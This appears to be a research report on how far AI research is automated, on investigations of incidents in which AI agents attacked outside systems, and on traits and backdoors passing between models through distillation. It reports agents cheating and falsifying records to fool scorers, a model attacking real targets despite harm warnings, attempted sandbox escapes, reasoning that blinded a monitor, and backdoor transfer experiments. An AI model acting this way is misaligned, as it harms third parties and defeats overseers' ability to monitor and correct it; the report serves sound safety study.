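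Modest changes to the inputs reverse this result. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 17% a point, which is above the threshold. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and keeping the other inputs the same lowers the threshold to about 7%, which puts the 9% above it.

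Other corrections have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Staff estimates of their own productivity also don't measure research output, which depends partly on compute.

Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is weak evidence that the threshold had not been reached by mid-2026, and it provides very little evidence of how far away it was. Whitfill also co-authored the study of compute and labour and the estimates of $r$, so these findings come from a small, overlapping group of researchers.

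### Measurements that would settle it

AI companies already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them above all to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing internally, how research spending divides among staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two would replace the guesses now used to estimate the return to research. The third relates to the quantity about which almost nothing is known. The next section examines the figures companies have released so far.

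Ord would also track generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If these stopped falling while AI took over more of the work, the most explosive growth would become unlikely. He also warns against inferring too much from the shape of a capability graph. Chess programs improve linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would show acceleration, but not that a singularity was coming.

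No one can tell from spending records what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. A company could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover. If the teams with little compute did nearly as well, compute would look like a weak bottleneck. Researchers could also test whether methods found in small training runs keep working in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

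The most informative of these tests is also the hardest to arrange. Checking whether a small-scale discovery still works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, and only a few companies have enough compute for one.

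## How much of AI research is automated now

AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic, and at OpenAI agents log more working hours than the researchers do. People still choose the problems, decide which results to believe, and step in when an agent goes wrong. Counts of code and hours therefore overstate how much of AI research is automated. When outside researchers gave agents two whole research projects, the results were poor.

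Most of the figures come from AI companies, which choose what to release and often use their own models as judges. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

### Output and shares of the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

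Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they probably didn't save the company four years of anyone's time, because it was unlikely to assign someone to the job for that long.

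OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure measures effort, so an agent that spends the night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had much more compute.

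In September, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

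Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. That may be the only practical way to rate so much text, but the result depends on what the models classify as leading. If an agent finishes a task after three corrections, one rater might put it at level 3 and another at level 4. A constant bias of this kind would affect the 26% figure more than the rise since February. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, even if the exact share is unreliable.

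### Tasks with a fixed goal

Agents do best when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on how much it can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

A 52x speed-up is possible only if about 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code a company uses for its largest training runs, so the 52x figure does not measure how much faster Anthropic can train its real models. Anthropic makes the same point in a footnote and recommends comparing the models with one another and with the human result.

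METR tried a similar task on much more efficient code from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026 and allowed up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

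METR then worked out what people would have charged for the same progress. It interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had a Claude model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, most of it on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain would cost roughly $2,500.

METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people and the agent achieve equal gains. Suppose an agent finds a 1% gain for $1,000 and then gets stuck. People would gain only about 0.4% for $1,000, but they would catch up at $2,500 and do better beyond that, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. The actual estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, while all the human work on the contest cost an estimated $250,000.

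The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but called most of them parameter tweaks. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The study covers only agents working alone, whereas most researchers use them as assistants.

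Agents may do better with more money and a different method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a report by the Prime Intellect team that agents using a large automated search beat the human baseline on the same contest. Newer models may also do better, as METR's test did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its September report, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows for this, and human interns need help too. But the system's successes often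 relied on help from a researcher, and 3.1 days of agent work still take some of a person's time.

### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known attempt to put such tasks on a single scale. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

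$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. If $k$ were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test the model on. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner than a human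 would.

Cheating makes time horizons harder to interpret. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol three time horizons, depending on whether it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, counted them as successes or left them out. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it four times without cheating, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if those runs are left out. Counting cheating as failure puts the model's 50% time horizon below 16 hours, while the other two methods put it above.

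The strict rule seems the most useful for measuring automation, because a company can't build a better model out of a faked result. But the rule may understate what a model can do, since a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been available.

### Research judgement

A system that builds its own successor would also have to decide what to try next. Anthropic tested this using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

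Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. These rates are higher than they would be for a typical sample, because Anthropic chose moments when the human choice left room for improvement. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

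A rough calculation shows how much the choice of moments matters. Suppose a share $q$ of all decisions are like those in the unfavourable set and the rest are like those in the favourable one. The model's suggestion then wins more than half the time only if

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q) > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > 0.68.$$

Claude's judgement would be better than a researcher's overall only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions, which is unlikely. This is only a rough guide, because real sessions also include many middling moments that fit neither set.

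The 127 moments were meant to check the judge, and they do rule out a simple bias toward Claude's answers, but they don't remove the effect of hindsight. The judge was given the outcome of the human's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the suggestion looks good beside a known mistake and poor beside a known success. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

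Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' judgement over whole projects with two *shadow evaluations*. In each, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had researchers who wrote the paper review the result as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

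The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each project, plus computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They didn't get stuck on technical errors, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to. But the reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

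The agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful ones existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent, so more time would probably not have saved the papers. AI reviewers repeatedly raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed the fatal ones in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats but continued in the same direction. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results.

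Two papers are a very small sample, though another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some reviewers are co-authors of the study, as are Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued that AI will transform society only gradually. The team has released the reviews and, for one of the projects, the agent's full logs, so other experts can check the verdict.

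The larger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this sort of judgement. Anthropic argues that new paradigms arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up research a great deal while people supply the occasional good idea. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. The NanoGPT speedrun fits poorly with Anthropic's argument. It consists almost entirely of small improvements on a known measure, yet once people had made the easy ones, the agents METR tested added very little.

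### The overall pace

Even a heavily automated company may not progress much faster, because the work that isn't automated limits its overall speed (Amdahl's law). The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. In a risk report published that month, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

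METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence on the pace of progress. METR worked with the company for 11 weeks and saw results from unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had since March 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to account for other uncertainties. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI.

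METR's estimate broadly fits Anthropic's August statement. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double. The comparison is loose because METR's baseline was a period when AI was already helping a little, while Anthropic's was having no AI at all. METR's estimate is also about two months newer.

Anthropic's staff believe the gains are much larger. In March they estimated a fourfold gain, and in informal Slack polls in October some employees put it as high as twelvefold. Both kinds of estimate could be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the research process four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic also acknowledges that people may misjudge their own productivity.

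METR gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index of benchmarks behind the 1.9 figure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further, and METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

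Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that drawback in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets.

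### A series that would show the loop closing

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. A more detailed version of that measure would be the most useful single one to track over time. Developers try out changes to the training method, data and code, and keep those that help. For each change they keep, they could record how much it improved the model at a fixed amount of compute, and whether an AI system proposed it, tested it and judged the result without a person stepping in. The closer AI's share of the total improvement came to 100%, the closer AI systems would be to improving themselves without people.

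Such a series would be hard to inflate with extra code or idle agents, because it would count each change only by how much it improves the model. It would also capture judgement, which most of the existing figures leave out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several other metrics, including capital's share of research spending. That share should rise as machines replace staff, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips. The overall pace matters more for how much time people have to respond, but it can double while people remain in charge, as it roughly did at Anthropic.

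Credit would sometimes be hard to assign because changes affect one another, so their separate gains don't simply add up. A researcher who rejects nine of an agent's ideas has also contributed something to the tenth. An outside evaluator would need to check the records. No company publishes these figures yet. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, so the share at Anthropic was probably still small in October 2026.

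## Whether the model or its surroundings caused the incidents

Investigators can test how much a model contributed to an incident by putting other models in the same environment and comparing what they do. They can test how much the environment contributed by keeping the model and changing one condition at a time, such as the instructions or whether the task has a solution. By late October 2026, Anthropic and AISI had made both kinds of comparison for some of the incidents.

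Explaining an incident requires comparing both the models and their surroundings. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests on each of two models and mistakenly leaves the internet connected in 20 of each model's tests. The first model attacks outsiders in eight of its connected runs (40%), and the second in one (5%). Sealing the network would prevent all of these attacks, so the open connection was necessary for the harm. But both models had the same connection, so it can't explain why one attacked eight times as often.

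The same applies to Anthropic's four incidents, which sealed environments would very likely have prevented. An open connection only makes an attack possible, but other features of the surroundings might help explain why the agents attacked. For example, an impossible task can lead an agent to look for another way to succeed.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself on recognising a real target. On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment. It still treated the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but it also found two recurring forms of misalignment:

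- **Biased reasoning:** the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.
- **Recklessness:** the model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards. It now faults the models' conduct, but it found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. This diagnosis is based on three of the four incidents, because the January case was discovered too late to be studied in the same depth.

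### Testing what the models believed

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents so that it could stop relying on the models' stated beliefs. Researchers edited the evidence at a chosen point in the saved record of a run, then had the model continue from there many times. If a model attacks because it thinks its target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it stop.

Researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, committed to its plan. This mostly failed to stop it. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same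 thing in 22% of replays.

Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. Its earlier actions seem to have affected how it read new evidence. They also made it less likely to follow instructions. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but only 40% when three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

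The model also admitted possible harm more often when researchers described a question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% against 13%). Tools for examining its internal activity found weak signs of unexpressed doubts, but Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

Mythos 5's reasoning also weakened a safeguard. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review records afterwards flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in this incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Monitoring failures like this one result partly from the model's own behavior.

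Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It knew its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. A registration record showing a long-established business only reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged the target from 69% to about 67%. A notice on the target's own system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read data. An explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. The lack of such a ban therefore explains much of what Opus 4.7 did.

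The environment automatically shut down the unreleased research model's assigned target machine. In replays, researchers added an instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. The model had also decided to stop attacking a real company, which encouraged Anthropic in July. But when researchers restarted the model at that point and gave it up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

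If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would have had about a two-thirds chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### The re-enactments

Replays have a weakness, which is that the model starts from a record of its own bad behaviour and may simply continue the pattern. Anthropic therefore also built re-enactments that begin at the start of a task. An automated auditor, itself an AI system, simulates the environment and the people in it. Anthropic used three scenarios:

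- **Capture the flag:** the only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Severely harmful actions include breaking into a third party's system, deceiving a person and planting malicious software.
- **Sandbox escape:** the model gets ordinary programming work that it can't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its environment.
- **Hugging Face:** a simplified version of the July attack, with an impossible task, a rule that other routes don't count, and a message board where other agents have left notes.

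| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
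| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat | not reported | not reported | 38% |

In capture the flag, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as any other model. The most informative comparison is between two versions of Opus 4.8, one of which Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating. That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary version never did. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training can produce the behaviour even when the environment stays the same.

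The scenario also matters. Mythos 5's rate was 82% in capture the flag and zero in the Hugging Face re-enactment. An explicit rule against other routes may have helped, although OpenAI's agents had ignored a similar rule in July. The scenarios also differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the rule alone.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the re-enactments, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. A fairly low rate is not reassuring either, because Opus 4.7 did better in capture the flag than either of the newest models, yet it had attacked a real company in four separate runs.

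The absolute rates are probably too high, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Also, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, for instance, the model accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The re-enactments therefore can't show how often a model would harm people it believed were real.

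Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that its choice between two versions of the model probably made the problem worse. One version was trained on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other skipped these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so it became Mythos 5.

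Anthropic now says it was a mistake to drop the impossible tasks. It later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with more of these tasks. That copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5 itself.

Anthropic was judging its own models, in scenarios it chose, and relied heavily on AI graders, whose work its staff could only partly check. Its conclusions still need an outside check, even though they are harsher than July's and so don't look like an attempt to protect the company. METR agreed to carry out that check, with broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its November report on the pace of Anthropic's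 research was a separate project, as The Indian Express notes.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

METR and Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

The evidence comes from the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had a general way to produce correct flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by a forbidden route. They hoped records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer decided. One leading coordinator also hoped to find a link to the computers running its task, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found none.

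At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read showed clear interest in falsifying their own records. In the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. This looks like reward hacking on a very large scale.

However, some agents ran experiments to help the others at the risk of ruining their own chances, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. They may have done this partly because they had little to lose, since recruiting agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets. OpenAI had also trained the research model to work with other agents. Agents that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical but thought it would help their peers.

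The surroundings contributed as well. METR and Redwood found that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and that launching tens of thousands of agents at once gave each agent others to work with. Most of the attacking agents ran on the research model, but this doesn't prove that it was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the share also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

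METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. OpenAI also removed some information about the research model's training. The investigators couldn't run that model, so they couldn't change a condition and try again. They also warn that Sol, which did most of the reading for them, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Their account of the agents' motives may therefore be too favourable.

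### Tests where nobody left a connection open by mistake

AISI deliberately connected the agents to the internet in its July tests, so a misconfigured network can't explain what happened. Internet access was standard in its hacking tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The flawed prompt and missing rules may have contributed, but they don't easily explain why Mythos 5 overstepped so much more often than the other models.

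AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the incident on 23 October. Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the record of the most serious run. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of its replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

AISI found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to Dir.bg's *AI модел продължил кибератака въпреки предупреждения за вреда на хора*. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the model carried on in 98% of cases after researchers told it that it was harming people.

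This is more worrying than the September result, when a clear statement that the host was real stopped the original plan. The wording of the warnings and the model's earlier actions may explain the difference. Mythos 5 may also have disbelieved some of the warnings, since AISI found that it often treated real targets as simulated. But it also often acknowledged the harm and continued anyway, so mistaking real targets for simulated ones does not fully explain its behavior.

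Newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved the models or because they had realised they were in a test.

According to Kumari, AISI noted that models other than Mythos 5 had also carried out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks* in simulated tests. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install.

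### What each explanation predicted

The same partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes them as one problem in the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures. The shared partner helps explain why similar gaps kept appearing, but it can't explain AISI's runs or why models behaved so differently when researchers put them in the same situation.

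Agents also overstep outside hacking exercises. Anthropic has since disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder case through a police website, and that its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. In its September assessment, Anthropic suggested that training mostly in simulated environments may make its models too ready to assume they are in a simulation. That might explain why an agent would treat a real form as practice, but nobody has shown that it does.

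| Explanation | What it predicted | What investigators found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty infrastructure | No outside harm in sealed environments; similar behaviour from any model with an open connection | Sealing would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but models differed greatly under the same conditions |
| Difficulty of safe engineering | Several faults combine in ways that careful teams miss | Impossible tasks, open connections and a misled monitor fit well, though most complicated accidents would |
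| Brittle optimisation | Agents pursue the score, especially after training that rewards cheating | OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer; training to cheat raised Opus 4.8's attack rate from 0% to 38% |
| Misalignment | One model oversteps repeatedly in different settings | Mythos 5 did so in two real incidents and two of three re-enactments, but showed no goal beyond its task |
| Misuse and human decisions | A malicious user caused the harm, or different choices would have reduced it | No malicious user; Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably made it worse |

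The evidence that the model itself was the cause is strongest for Mythos 5. It overstepped in several settings and often continued after warnings, which is enough to call it misaligned in the sense used here. The surroundings explain more of what Opus 4.7 did, since clear instructions stopped it. The motive of OpenAI's research model is fairly clear, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test how it would have behaved under different conditions.

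### The re-runs that would decide

A better experiment would put every model involved, including OpenAI's research model, into copies of the same sealed environments from the start of the task. Researchers would vary four conditions separately: whether the task has a solution, whether the instructions state clear limits, whether the agent may give up without penalty, and whether it can see messages from other agents.

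If every model almost stopped attacking when given solvable tasks and clear limits, the surroundings would be mostly to blame. If one model kept attacking under all the conditions while others stopped, the case for misalignment would be much stronger. Developers could also compare copies of one model that had been rewarded for cheating to different degrees in training. If the attack rate rose with the amount of rewarded cheating, that would be evidence that the tendency came from brittle optimisation. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for a similar investigation of training to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

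Such an experiment would need many runs. A model that attacks in 1% of runs has about a 60% chance of completing 50 runs without an attack, and that chance falls to 5% only after roughly 300 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at that scale a 1% rate would mean hundreds of attacks.

The hardest problem is that a model may notice that it is in a simulation. To avoid this, researchers could put their own website on the real internet, tell the model that the site is off limits, and block its access to everything else. The model would then be right to think the site was real, and an attack would harm nobody outside the experiment. If the model still attacked the site, neither a missing rule nor a correct guess that it was in a simulation could explain the attack.

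## Whether flaws shrink or pass on as AI builds its successors

A rare fault in today's models matters to the forecast mainly if developers fail to remove it and each model passes it to the one it helps build. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic fear that misalignment could compound in this way, though they think models might solve the problem themselves. They warn that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

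In experiments published so far, traits copied from model to model have mostly stayed the same or weakened, although one kind of training can strengthen them. AI agents have repaired known faults in other models. Researchers know much less about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

### Small risks over many generations

Some invented numbers show how small risks add up. Suppose a model reliably stops when people tell it to, and each new generation keeps this property with probability 0.99. If a lost property never returns, the chance that it survives 50 generations is

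$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

Now suppose the developers' checks catch nine losses in ten, and each one is fixed before work goes on. The risk per generation falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of survival over 50 generations rises to $0.999^{50}$, or about 0.95. Those 50 generations would take twelve and a half years at one every three months, but less than two years at one every two weeks.

Both calculations assume that the risk is the same in every generation and that what happens in one doesn't affect the others. That could be too optimistic, because more capable models may be harder to check, and a model that has lost the property may help build and test the next one. If the risk started at 1% and doubled after every ten generations, the chance that the property survives without checks would be about 4%.

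The assumption could also be too pessimistic. Perhaps half of all development methods have a 2% chance of losing the property in each generation and the other half never lose it. The average risk is still 1% at first, but the property survives 50 generations in about 68% of cases because the reliable methods stay reliable. A loss may also be reversible. If developers had a 20% chance of restoring a lost property in each later generation, about 95% of the models in generation 50 would have it, so the repair rate matters as much as the rate of loss.

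### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), which they call *distillation*. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

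1. Tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue random sequences of numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train the student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes answers "cat". In one of Nief and colleagues' versions of the experiment, training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

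The effect usually requires the student and teacher to come from the same base model. A plausible reason is that the teacher's trait is a small shift in its internal numbers, which also slightly changes the sequences it writes. A student that starts from the same numbers can reproduce those sequences by shifting in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If the student and teacher share a starting point, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective.

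When the base models differ, the trait mostly fails to pass. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. A shared base model may not always be necessary, because in at least one later study a trait passed between models of different designs through ordinary language instead of numbers.

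Removing suspicious content from training data doesn't reliably stop a teacher model from passing traits to its students. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026), students picked up a preference for dolphins from faithful paraphrases of other text. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference (18.1 percentage points) as when it was unrelated (19.1 points). Checking the teacher for unwanted traits may work better. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents another method, which identified and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

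Cheating can pass from teacher to student, as can harmless traits such as a liking for dolphins. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher model so that it cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained only on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of the comparison teachers cheated no more than the original model.

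The team also gave a teacher a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its numbers answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none with a male name.

Those students were trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than finished text. A student trained only on the teacher's actual output began to show the backdoor after about 3.4 million examples. Dubiński and colleagues therefore claim only that such transfer is possible, and they don't establish how much it matters in commercial training.

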